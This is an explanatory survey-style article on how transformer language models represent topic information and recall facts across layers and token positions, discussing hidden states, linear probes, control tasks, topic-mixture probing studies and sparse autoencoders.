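# Topic information and factual recall in the middle layers of transformers

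## What does it mean for information to be in a layer or at a token?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which alters them. Training, not programmers, sets the weights that produce the vectors, so researchers have to find out by experiment what any one vector holds. Their field is called mechanistic interpretability.

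Much of this work concerns what a text is about and how models recall single facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. In a common view, topic information is spread over many tokens of a passage, while each fact is tied to particular tokens and recalled in the middle layers. Researchers use "in a layer" and "at a token" in several senses, so these terms need to be defined before that view can be tested.

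### The grid of hidden states

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its experiments on OpenAI's GPT models with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The expected next word is "Seattle". A figure in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of knowledge editing, shows that these models split "Needle" in two, so the prompt has seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown.

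Each token has a position, here from 1 to 7, and the model keeps one running vector per position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid, with positions along one side and layers along the other. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so the seven-token prompt yields 672 hidden states. In large models, each hidden state can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

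A simple sum links each state to the one before it:

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state at position i after layer l, a(i, l) is the output of that layer's attention, and m(i, l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), the feed-forward part of the layer. The starting vector h(i, 0) encodes only the token and its place in the sequence. The model computes its prediction from the hidden state at the last position after the last layer. Since every layer adds to the stream, information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

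The two added terms draw on different inputs. Attention consists of many units called heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each head as assigning weights to the current and earlier positions, gathering information from them in those proportions, and adding the result to the current stream. The MLP takes input only from the current position. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026), a paper about tracing data through applications built on language models, bases its theory on this fact. This account applies only partly to some newer designs. Hybrid models also contain state-space layers, which carry information across positions too, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) works with models that replace the plain sum over layers with a learned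 weighting of earlier outputs.

In GPT-like models, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The state at "le" can therefore draw on "The Space Needle" but not on the later words about location. This position is called the last subject token because it holds the final token of the name of the entity that the fact is about. It is also the first position where the whole name is available. The position of "downtown" is the answer position, from which the model predicts the missing word. To predict "Seattle" at position 7, the model must use attention to move information about the Space Needle there from positions 1 to 4.

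So a hidden state usually holds information about more than its own token. *InfoFlow* (2026), a theoretical framework, formalizes this by assigning each cell of the grid the set of input positions whose information is accessible there. At the start, each set contains only the cell's own position. A single head that gathers from the entire sequence can expand the set to every input position in one layer. In a GPT-like model, the head can expand it to every position up to the current one.

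### Topics, stored facts and facts in the prompt

*Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard statistical definition of a topic, taken from a model called latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). A topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. A geology topic, for instance, gives high probability to "mineral" and "sedimentary". A document has a mixture of topics, perhaps 70% geology and 30% politics, and LDA generates each word by drawing a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic. Topic information about a passage is information about its mixture of topics.

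Topic information belongs to the passage as a whole and depends little on word order. In LDA, shuffling the words doesn't change the inferred topic mixture at all. Order matters more in real text, but Zhang and colleagues argue that ignoring it is a reasonable approximation at the level of topics. They also give a reason to expect topic information inside a model that has only learned to predict the next token. The topic mixture so far changes the odds of every later word, so the model needs to estimate it to predict well.

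Meng and colleagues represent a factual association as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The order matters, since Seattle is not located in the Space Needle. The topic of a text does not determine the fact. A page on famous towers could be about the Space Needle or the Eiffel Tower, with much the same mixture of topics but a different city.

The running prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the model has to supply the city from its weights, which makes this a stored fact. If the prompt had begun with "The Space Needle has moved to Portland", Portland would be an in-context fact, present only in the states that the model computes while processing those words and lost once the prompt is removed. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls the weights parametric memory and the states activation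 memory.

A prompt can contradict what a model has memorized. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for Poland's capital. Over 47,299 prompts, the models gave the true, memorized capital 30% of the time on average, and larger models tended to do so more often. Rewording the question could shift the balance between memorized answers and answers taken from the prompt by tens of percentage points.

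However, a model that follows the prompt may not have set aside a stored fact, because it may not have had one. When Fouilhé and colleagues removed the false statements, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models did not name the right author for any of the books tested. On those questions, the models had no stored fact to compete with the prompt.

### Three senses of "distributed"

Researchers call information distributed when it is spread across several places, but those places may be dimensions of a vector, layers or token positions.

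Within one vector, a concept usually corresponds to a pattern over many numbers. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two ways this happens. In composition, the vector represents a green square by combining a feature for green with a feature for square. In superposition, patterns overlap so that the vector can represent more things than it has dimensions. Four on-off neurons have sixteen joint states, so they can give each of sixteen coloured shapes its own code, but a simple linear readout can no longer pick out most of the colours or shapes from such a code.

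Information can also be spread across layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extracted features from all the layers of an 18-layer model at once. Most features were strongest in one layer and weaker before and after it, but the decline was often gradual, and many features kept substantial strength across most of the model. Some of this follows from the update rule, because anything a layer writes stays in the residual stream by default. The update rule can't fully explain the spread, though, because the direction representing a feature also drifted from layer to layer. *fmxcoders* (2026), a later method of the same kind, is based on the further possibility that several MLPs build one feature jointly. So a claim that something is "in layer 15" is often best read as meaning that it is strongest around that layer.

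Topics and facts differ in how their information is distributed across token positions. Suppose that a passage has ten tokens, that a reader starts with even odds on whether it is about sport, and that each token adds 0.4 to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the passage is about sport. The total is 4.0, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−4), or 0.982. Deleting any one token lowers the total to 3.6 and the probability to 0.973. With five tokens deleted, the probability is still 0.881.

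Suppose a fact has the same total of 4.0, but all of it comes from one token. The probability is again 0.982. Deleting any of the other nine tokens doesn't change it, but deleting the token that does contribute lowers it to 0.5.

Adding up log-odds like this assumes that each token brings independent evidence, as LDA also assumes once the mixture is given. Real words overlap, so "goalkeeper" adds less after "penalty" than it would alone. A more serious problem is that the example describes the text, while the question is about the grid of hidden states. Attention can copy a finished result to many positions, as easily for a fact as for a topic. Ten hidden states can then each hold the full 4.0, and losing one removes no information. Attention can also collect a topic's scattered evidence at one position, where altering a single state might destroy all of it.

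The hypothesis left to test is that, in the middle layers, topic information spreads over many positions while factual information depends on a few. The definition of a topic supports the first half. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also supports it to some extent. Its training method assumes that high-level features stay similar between neighbouring tokens while low-level ones vary, but an assumption built into the training is weak evidence that models work that way. An argument from architecture supports the second half. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, attributes moving information between positions mainly to attention, and retrieving facts to the MLPs. An MLP works on one position at a time, so a fact it retrieves has to appear at a particular position first, though this doesn't show that the fact stays there.

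### Present, decodable and used

If a vector "contains" everything one could in principle work out from it, then the last vector of a prompt contains every topic and fact in the prompt, so this definition is too broad to help locate information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard GPT-like models, two different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last position. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, in which no two prompts shared a state. The final vector at "downtown" therefore identifies all seven tokens of the prompt, and with them everything that anyone could compute from those tokens.

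A stricter standard is that the information be decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can read it from the hidden state. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present, whether a linear classifier can extract it, and how complex a decoder is needed to extract it. A lot of information meets even this stricter standard. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues asked three models that process both images and text whether a certain object was in a picture. Linear classifiers recovered almost every attribute of the scene from the hidden states with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours of background objects that no question had mentioned.

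A model uses information if altering that information changes the output, and plenty of decodable information is not used in this sense. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model had picked the wrong answer from a set of candidates. A linear classifier applied to the final layer still identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance, so the right answer was decodable even though the model's output did not reflect it.

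A model can also use information that is hard to decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both this and the reverse in a transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, a classifier could decode the count only poorly from the states at the objects. Yet moving one such state from a two-object image into the same place in a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, a classifier could decode the count from these states with over 90% accuracy, but moving them did not change the answer. The model was small and the task artificial, so these results do not settle where language models store facts.

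In tests of use, later components can partly make up for the loss when researchers disable some attention heads, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. A small effect may therefore understate what a component normally contributes. A large effect shows that the component matters, but not what it does.

Most of the evidence on topics and facts comes from four methods. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to test whether a property can be decoded from hidden states. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the state from another run and measures the effect on the output. Causal tracing is the version that corrupts the subject and then restores single clean states. Attention blocking, which *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) calls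 attention knockout, prevents one position from attending to another at chosen layers, to test whether the prediction needs that path. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of thousands. Researchers can then check whether a feature lasts from one token to the next, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does.

For the running prompt, the hypothesis predicts that replacing the middle-layer state at "le" with one from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower will make the model less likely to answer "Seattle", and that the same swap at "is" will have little effect. In a long passage about sport, swapping any one state should have little effect on the topic, but swapping most of them together should change it.

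## What can a probe show about topics and facts?

A probe needs only a model's hidden states and a set of labels, so it is the easiest of the four methods to apply. It also easily produces high scores, so much of the work in a good probing study goes into estimating how well the probe would have done without anything the model has learned.

### How a linear probe works

Researchers start by running the model on labelled texts and saving some of its hidden states. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which probes models for the abilities a query calls for, saves the state at the last token of each prompt, at every layer, before the model generates an answer. Other studies average the states across all tokens in a text. A probe on the average can succeed even if each position holds only a little of the information, whereas a probe on the last token succeeds only if attention has gathered the information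 there.

Either way, each text yields one vector h per layer. The probe multiplies h by a matrix W and adds a vector b, which gives one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

s = Wh + b, and p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Training adjusts W and b, but not the language model, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −Σ_k y_k ln p_k, averaged over the training texts. The target y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, unless the probe predicts topics, in which case y_k is topic k's share of the text. Suppose a text is 70% geology, 20% politics and 10% sport, and the probe's scores for the three are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the loss is 0.808. Probabilities that matched the topic shares exactly would give 0.802, the lowest possible loss for this text.

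For a numerical property such as latitude, researchers usually replace the softmax with ridge regression, which predicts the number as a weighted sum of the entries of h and penalizes large weights. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

The probe then has to predict labels for texts it was not trained on, and these texts must not be near copies of the training texts. Fedzechkina and colleagues made several noisy versions of each image and kept all versions of an image together in either the training set or the test set, so that their probes could not succeed by recognizing an image from training.

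To compare layers, researchers train a separate probe on each one, as *Structured but Silent* does, and plot accuracy against depth. The curve shows how easily a linear classifier can read the property at each depth. That depends on what else the states contain, so the peak doesn't necessarily mark where the model keeps the information.

### What the probe itself contributes

A probe has its own weights, 15,380 of them when each hidden state has 768 numbers and there are 20 topics. It might therefore learn the task from the labels and use the hidden states only to tell words apart.

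Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. No language model could have learned these random labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the main task minus accuracy on the control task.

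On ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, a linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reached 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was almost indistinguishable by accuracy on the real task, at 97.3%, but it reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if the layer represented grammar no better. The same could happen with topics, since the words of a text reveal much about its topic.

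*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for removing the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in a control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so it also depends on the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Its probes don't need tuning for selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still explains probe accuracy in terms of control tasks and selectivity.

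Control tasks do not carry over directly to topics because a document, unlike a word, usually appears only once. A probe can memorize a random label for a word and use it when the word recurs. If researchers gave documents random labels, any probe would score at chance on new documents, however much it could memorize. Work on topics and facts therefore relies on other comparisons.

One baseline is an untrained model with the same architecture but random weights. Its states still differ from word to word, so it shows what a probe can do with word identity alone. Another is the average of a text's static word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector learned from which words tend to occur together. This average ignores word order and context, so it shows how well a probe can do with word associations alone.

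Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used two further controls to guard against unfair comparisons. Longer vectors give a probe more weights to fit, so he compressed hidden states of up to 4,096 numbers to 300, the length of the static vectors he compared them with. He also held out whole groups, such as all the places on one continent. With a random split, a probe can do well on new places just by identifying their country, because its training data included other places from the same country.

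### Why next-word prediction should involve topics

*Deep de Finetti* is an early attempt to derive what a probe should find before looking for it. Zhang and colleagues start from exchangeability. A sequence of words is exchangeable if shuffling it doesn't change its probability. De Finetti's theorem shows that such a sequence, provided it could in principle go on forever, behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden parameter θ and then drawn every word independently given θ. Writing out the theorem for n + 1 words, dividing by the probability of the first n, and applying Bayes' rule gives:

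p(x_{n+1} | x_1, ..., x_n) = ∫ p(x_{n+1} | θ) p(θ | x_1, ..., x_n) dθ

The left side is what a GPT-like model learns to predict. The right side averages over every possible θ, weighting each by its probability given the words so far. Suppose θ has only two possible values, sport and politics, and the text so far makes sport 80% likely. If "goal" makes up 2% of the words in sport and 0.5% in politics, its probability as the next word is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 1.7%. A model that gets this probability right for every word behaves as though it had inferred the topic.

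Zhang and colleagues take θ to be the topic mixture in LDA. A word's probability is then the average of its probabilities under each topic, weighted by that topic's share. This simplifies the integral, so a model can predict the next word using only the expected share of each topic given the words so far. With 20 topics, that is 20 numbers, and researchers can train a linear probe to estimate them.

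The theorem constrains a model's predictions but not its hidden states. Two models could make identical predictions but store the mixture in different formats, only one of which a linear probe could read. So the argument gives a reason to look for topic information, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will find it.

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, extended the argument to other kinds of data. They argue that a good predictor should keep a summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the next token, and need not keep the tokens themselves. They trained small, three-layer transformers on artificial sequences, including sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve. Linear probes on the state at the tenth number could read the mean and spread of the first ten numbers, as well as the tenth number, but recovered the other nine only roughly.

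Other sequences came from a hidden Markov model, in which each token depends on an unseen condition that changes from step to step. Probes recovered the probabilities of the next condition with about 91% accuracy, but reached only about 60% for a closely related quantity that wasn't needed for prediction. The results fit the idea that next-token training favours summaries, and they show such a summary at a single position, though the transformers were tiny and the data was simple.

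### Recovering topic mixtures

Zhang and colleagues first tested the topic hypothesis on artificial text that satisfied the theorem exactly. They used an LDA model with five topics and a 1,000-word vocabulary to generate 10,000 documents of 100 words each. They trained two models on these documents: a four-layer, GPT-style transformer and a small BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They then froze both models, trained probes to predict the true topic mixture of 1,000 new documents, and tested the probes on another 1,000.

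For comparison, they trained word embeddings and a probe together only to predict topics. They also fitted LDA, which matches the structure of the data and so should give an upper bound. The parameter α controls how evenly LDA mixes topics, and higher values make the largest topic harder to identify. The table gives the share of documents for which each method identified the largest topic.

| Method | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
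|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style transformer | 82.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Small BERT | 83.6% | 51.5% | 46.6% |
| Word embeddings trained with the probe | 85.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| LDA | 87.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% |

A probe that read only the transformer's state at the last token came within about four points of LDA on the easiest data. The word embeddings unsurprisingly did better than the transformer at every setting, since LDA generates documents whose topics depend only on which words they contain. A probe could therefore score in the eighties on this task without anything a language model computes in context.

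Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a further control, in which they generated five datasets, each from a different topic model, trained a transformer on each, and trained probes to predict every dataset's topics from every transformer's states. Probes on the GPT-style transformers did well only on the dataset that their own transformer had been trained on. The contrast was weaker with BERT. If the transformers had merely given each word a distinct vector and the probes had learned the topics themselves, the probes should have done well on all 25 pairings of dataset and transformer.

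This is the best evidence in the paper that the transformer contributes something. All five datasets used the same words and differed only in how the words were grouped into topics. A transformer's states thus kept the distinctions that mattered for its own topics and lost many that other groupings needed. The control serves the same purpose as a control task in probing for parts of speech.

For real text, Zhang and colleagues used WikiText-103, which contains Wikipedia articles that editors had rated good or featured, and 20 Newsgroups, which contains about 18,000 informal posts. Nobody knows the true topic mixture of a real document, so they fitted LDA to each collection and used its estimates as the target. With 20 topics, probes on GPT-2-large matched LDA's largest topic for 88.5% of the WikiText-103 documents. Random guessing would match 5%, but probes on an untrained GPT-2 matched 58.1%.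 On 20 Newsgroups, probes on the best model matched 62.9%, compared with 27.3% for the untrained one.

The probe was therefore right on more than half the documents even when the language model was untrained. This is probably because random weights still give different words different vectors. Averaging these vectors over a document preserves a rough record of its word counts, from which the probe can estimate topics. The fairest way to measure what training added is to compare models of the same size. The smallest trained GPT-2 reached 86.7%, which is 28.6 points higher than the untrained model of that size.

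That gain could arise because training teaches a model to infer topics from context, or simply because it gives related words similar vectors. Zhang and colleagues did not test static word embeddings on the real text, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. They did make a similar comparison in the artificial setting, and the embeddings did better.

The WikiText-103 scores also rest on 60 test documents, each worth 1.7 points. A 30-point gap between a trained and an untrained model is far too large to be chance, but the gap of about two points between GPT-2 and BERT amounts to a single document. The 20 Newsgroups comparison, with 7,532 test posts, better supports the finding that models trained on next-word prediction scored higher than BERT. GPT-2 reached 61.4% on that dataset and BERT reached 56.3%.

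Networks other than transformers also carry topic information. Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023), in *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, probed an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word and has no attention. They tested whether its state after part of a document predicted the topic mixture that a separate model inferred from the same words. On Associated Press news, a linear probe on the trained LSTM explained 62% of the variance in the mixture and identified the largest topic 34% of the time, compared with 13% and 3.6% for an untrained LSTM. Building an explicit topic model into the LSTM didn't consistently improve its word predictions, as expected if the network already tracked topics well enough.

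If probes detect topics largely from word identity, they should do well at any depth. Zhang and colleagues report roughly this result, with earlier and later layers encoding topic mixtures equally well, but they don't give scores for each layer. More recently, *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026) used hidden states from a small model, ERNIE-4.5-0.3B, as input for learning the topics of 20 Newsgroups. The resulting topics were scored on how well they matched the actual newsgroups, and the scores were 0.501 with a middle layer, 0.512 at three-quarters depth and 0.520 with the final layer. The differences are small and, if anything, are evidence against the idea that topic information is concentrated in the middle layers.

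Finding the topic mixture with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues trained probes at 100 points along the posts in 20 Newsgroups and compared each probe's success with how well GPT-2 predicted the token there. Over 701,243 tokens, perplexity, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.15 lower where the probe had the topic right, after adjustment for the position and the document. This difference is real but small compared with the 0.78 drop in perplexity from the beginning of a post to its end. It also doesn't show that topic information caused the better predictions, because some stretches of text may just be easier for both the model and the probe.

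LDA also limits all these experiments because it uses only word counts, so matching its topics doesn't test whether a model understands anything beyond a text's vocabulary. Two newer methods run topic models on SAE features instead of words. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) compares word-based LDA with a feature-based version on a poem by Phillis Wheatley, an eighteenth-century American poet who was enslaved as a child. Both found the poem's religious theme, but LDA's other topics were broad poetic ones, while the feature-based version found one topic on historical and civic concepts and another on race and cultural identity. *Beyond Top Words* (2026) compares topic mixtures inferred from SAE features with human topic labels, so it doesn't treat LDA's output as the correct answer.

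### When topic explains success on other tasks

If topics are easy to read, a probe for another property might succeed by detecting the topic instead. *Topic Aware Probing* (2024) tests for this by splitting a dataset into topics and training a probe on sentences from one of them. It then tests the probe on new sentences from that topic and on sentences from the others. If the probe relies on topic, it should do worse on the other topics.

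The study applied this to BERT and to RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, each with 12 layers. It averaged the states of each sentence's tokens and used a probe with one hidden layer. In one task, the probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words were swapped, which leaves the topic unchanged. In another, it had to tell whether a sentence used a potential idiom idiomatically or literally. Each score below is an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. GloVe is a set of static word embeddings.

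| Sentence vectors | Swapped words, same topic | Swapped words, other topics | Idioms, same topic | Idioms, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.497 |
| GloVe | 0.509 | 0.501 | 0.775 | 0.657 |
| BERT, first layer | 0.533 | 0.522 | 0.790 | 0.692 |
| BERT, eighth layer | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.861 | 0.771 |
| RoBERTa, tenth layer | 0.939 | 0.931 | 0.893 | 0.788 |

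On the swapped-word task, a change of topic made almost no difference, and GloVe did no better than random numbers, so BERT's success must come from what its layers compute about word order. On the idiom task, GloVe scored well above chance, and every set of vectors lost about a tenth of a point on unfamiliar topics. This loss stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 in all layers of both models, even as overall performance rose towards the middle layers and fell near the end. The information added by the deeper layers helped about as much on unfamiliar topics as on familiar ones.

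*Topic Aware Probing* notes that part of the loss in the idiom result may come from new expressions rather than new topics. Sentences with the same expression tend to fall into the same topic, especially when the expression is literal, so testing a probe on new topics often means testing it on new expressions too.

*Topic Aware Probing* also concludes that BERT and RoBERTa rely primarily on topic information, which is harder to accept. It treats GloVe as a measure of topic, but probes on GloVe also predicted the tense of a sentence's main verb with an AUC of 0.93, close to BERT's best of 0.95. Tense shows in the form of words and has little to do with topic. GloVe is better seen as a measure of whatever can be learned from the words, including topic, tense and number. The conclusion is also based on correlations of 0.28 and 0.33 between how much a task depends on topic and how well the models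 did on it. With so few tasks, correlations that weak could easily be due to chance.

### Places and historical figures

Probes for facts raise the same problem. In a 2024 study, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to read the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the hidden states of Llama-2 models. They took the probes' success as evidence that the models had learned more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz reran the analysis on the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, using static word embeddings instead of hidden states.

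For the language models, he gave each name alone as the prompt and applied his probes to the state at the name's last token (the last subject token). For the static embeddings, he averaged the vectors of the words in the name. The table compares some of the results on test items.

| Input to the probe | Latitude, R² | Longitude, R² | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
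| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, last token before the first layer | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of all tokens before the first layer | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 of 32 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Static vectors explain about half the variance. They can do this because the words associated with a place often vary by region. For instance, the vectors for names of places farther east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for names of places farther west are closer to those for "ucla" and "purdue".

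Llama-2's layers add a good deal to what the static embeddings provide, and most of the gain comes from processing the name in context. Compressing the states to 300 numbers lowered R² by no more than 0.02, so the advantage doesn't come from longer vectors. Having all parts of a name in one place doesn't explain it either, since averaging the tokens before the first layer brought Llama-2 only to about the level of the static embeddings.

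Barenholtz then asked what kind of information the layers add. Assigning every place its country's average coordinates would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and assigning every person the average year of death for their century would give nearly 1.00. A high R² can therefore come from sorting items into broad groups. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted and true latitudes was 0.35, against 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, correlations were at most 0.12, so no word embedding or language model meaningfully ordered people by year of death.

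Part of the advantage also comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Two towns with the same name get the same averaged word vector. Barenholtz therefore also tried a set of vectors with one for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles linked with it. On the items with such a vector, R² was 0.79 for both coordinates, which matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, but was below Llama-2's 0.89 and 0.90. For year of death, R² was 0.80, about the same as Llama-2's 0.82.

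This comparison favours the static vectors in one respect, because each is already matched to the correct article, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding, and does not claim that language models lack internal maps.

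His own results give some evidence of finer detail. He removed from Llama-2's hidden states everything that a linear map could predict from an item's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlation with latitude within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55. Most of the ordinary probe's weights had probably gone to telling countries apart, since that reduces its error most. So a linear probe can understate the detail in a hidden state as well as overstate it.

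When Barenholtz held out whole continents, the probe's predictions were less accurate, for every set of vectors, than guessing the average location of the held-out places. When he held out periods of history, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, and negative for the static vectors. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and larger models may do better. But a probe that had found a real map or timeline should extend it at least partly to places and periods missing from its training data.

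These probes seem to pick up mostly topic information rather than individual facts. Texts about a country or a century share a vocabulary, as texts about geology or sport do, and a name can be associated with that country or century without specifying a place or a date. A factual association requires the exact object. For the places with a Wikipedia vector, half of the Llama-2 probe's predictions were off by more than 758 km, while Seattle and Portland are less than 300 km apart. A model may well complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" correctly, but a probe with errors of that size can't show that the model has recalled Seattle, or that the state at "le" leads it to that answer.

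## Is topic information spread over many tokens?

A probe that reads the average of a document's hidden states, or only the last one, can identify the topic but can't show how many positions encode it. Researchers need to track a signal across tokens to find that out. Sparse autoencoders provide such signals by splitting each hidden state into features that can be active at some positions and inactive at others.

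### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the hidden states of a finished language model. If x is a hidden state, the SAE computes a list of features f and then a reconstruction x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and the SAE also sets all but the largest entries of f to zero. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* both use about 16,000 features, with around 20 active at a typical token. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and x̂. Researchers then collect the texts that activate a feature most and work out what those texts have in common, often with another language model's help.

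This training treats every token as a separate example. The loss doesn't reward a feature for staying active from one word to the next, and a batch usually mixes tokens from unrelated texts. At the word "the" in a geology article, much of what distinguishes the hidden state may be information about the word itself and its place in the sentence. With only 20 features available, an SAE may reduce its error more by encoding those local details than by encoding the article's topic.

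*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* gives examples of features from a public SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B, including one for "The" at the start of sentences. It considers whether language models encode little beyond such surface patterns, or whether SAEs miss other information the models encode. It favours the second explanation, which the success of topic probes on raw hidden states supports. SAEs do leave something out, since 20 features per token capture only about three-quarters of the variance in Gemma's states.

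### Features trained to change slowly

Temporal SAE training relies on an assumption from linguistics that the subject of a passage stays the same for many words while grammar changes from word to word. The SAE assigns 20% of its features to a high-level group and 80% to a low-level group. The high-level features are trained to reconstruct as much of the hidden state as they can on their own, and the low-level features reconstruct what remains.

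A further term, the contrastive loss, applies only to the high-level group. A batch contains pairs of neighbouring tokens, each pair from a different place in the training data. Let z_i be the high-level features at the later token of pair i, z'_i those at the earlier token, and s the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Each pair contributes

−ln [exp(s(z_i, z'_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_i, z'_j))]

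and a matching term with the two tokens in reversed roles. The loss is low when a token's features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other texts.

Suppose a batch has one pair from a geology article and one from a football report. If the high-level features have a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 across pairs, each term of the loss is −ln(e/(e + 1)), or about 0.31. If the features never change, every similarity is 1 and each term rises to ln 2, or about 0.69, so constant features don't minimize the loss.

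The method is thus designed to make its high-level features smooth, but it uses no subject labels, so those features may not match subjects. The paper tested whether they do on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It used probes to predict a token's subject, the question it came from and its part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than two standard kinds of SAE on subject and source question, and about as well on part of speech.

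The paper also varied the training and repeated the test on Pythia-160M with probes that could read only five features. The table shows how performance changed.

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Source question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty on changes between neighbours, with no contrast between texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Comparison with a random token up to 24 positions back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
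| Half of all features in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |

Comparing tokens over a longer distance made it much easier to identify the source question, but not the subject. Features can therefore become better at distinguishing individual texts without becoming better at distinguishing subjects. The result for subjects is more informative than the gain on source questions, because the loss directly rewards similar features for tokens from the same text.

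A trained Temporal SAE reads one hidden state at a time, so if a subject feature is active at some position, the state at that position must hold information about the subject. The paper also reports running a Temporal SAE on a text that joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Some features stayed active after the text had moved on to unrelated material. The later words don't easily explain this, so the model had probably carried some of the earlier context forward. This is only one example, but it is the kind of evidence needed to support the hypothesis that topic information is spread over many tokens.

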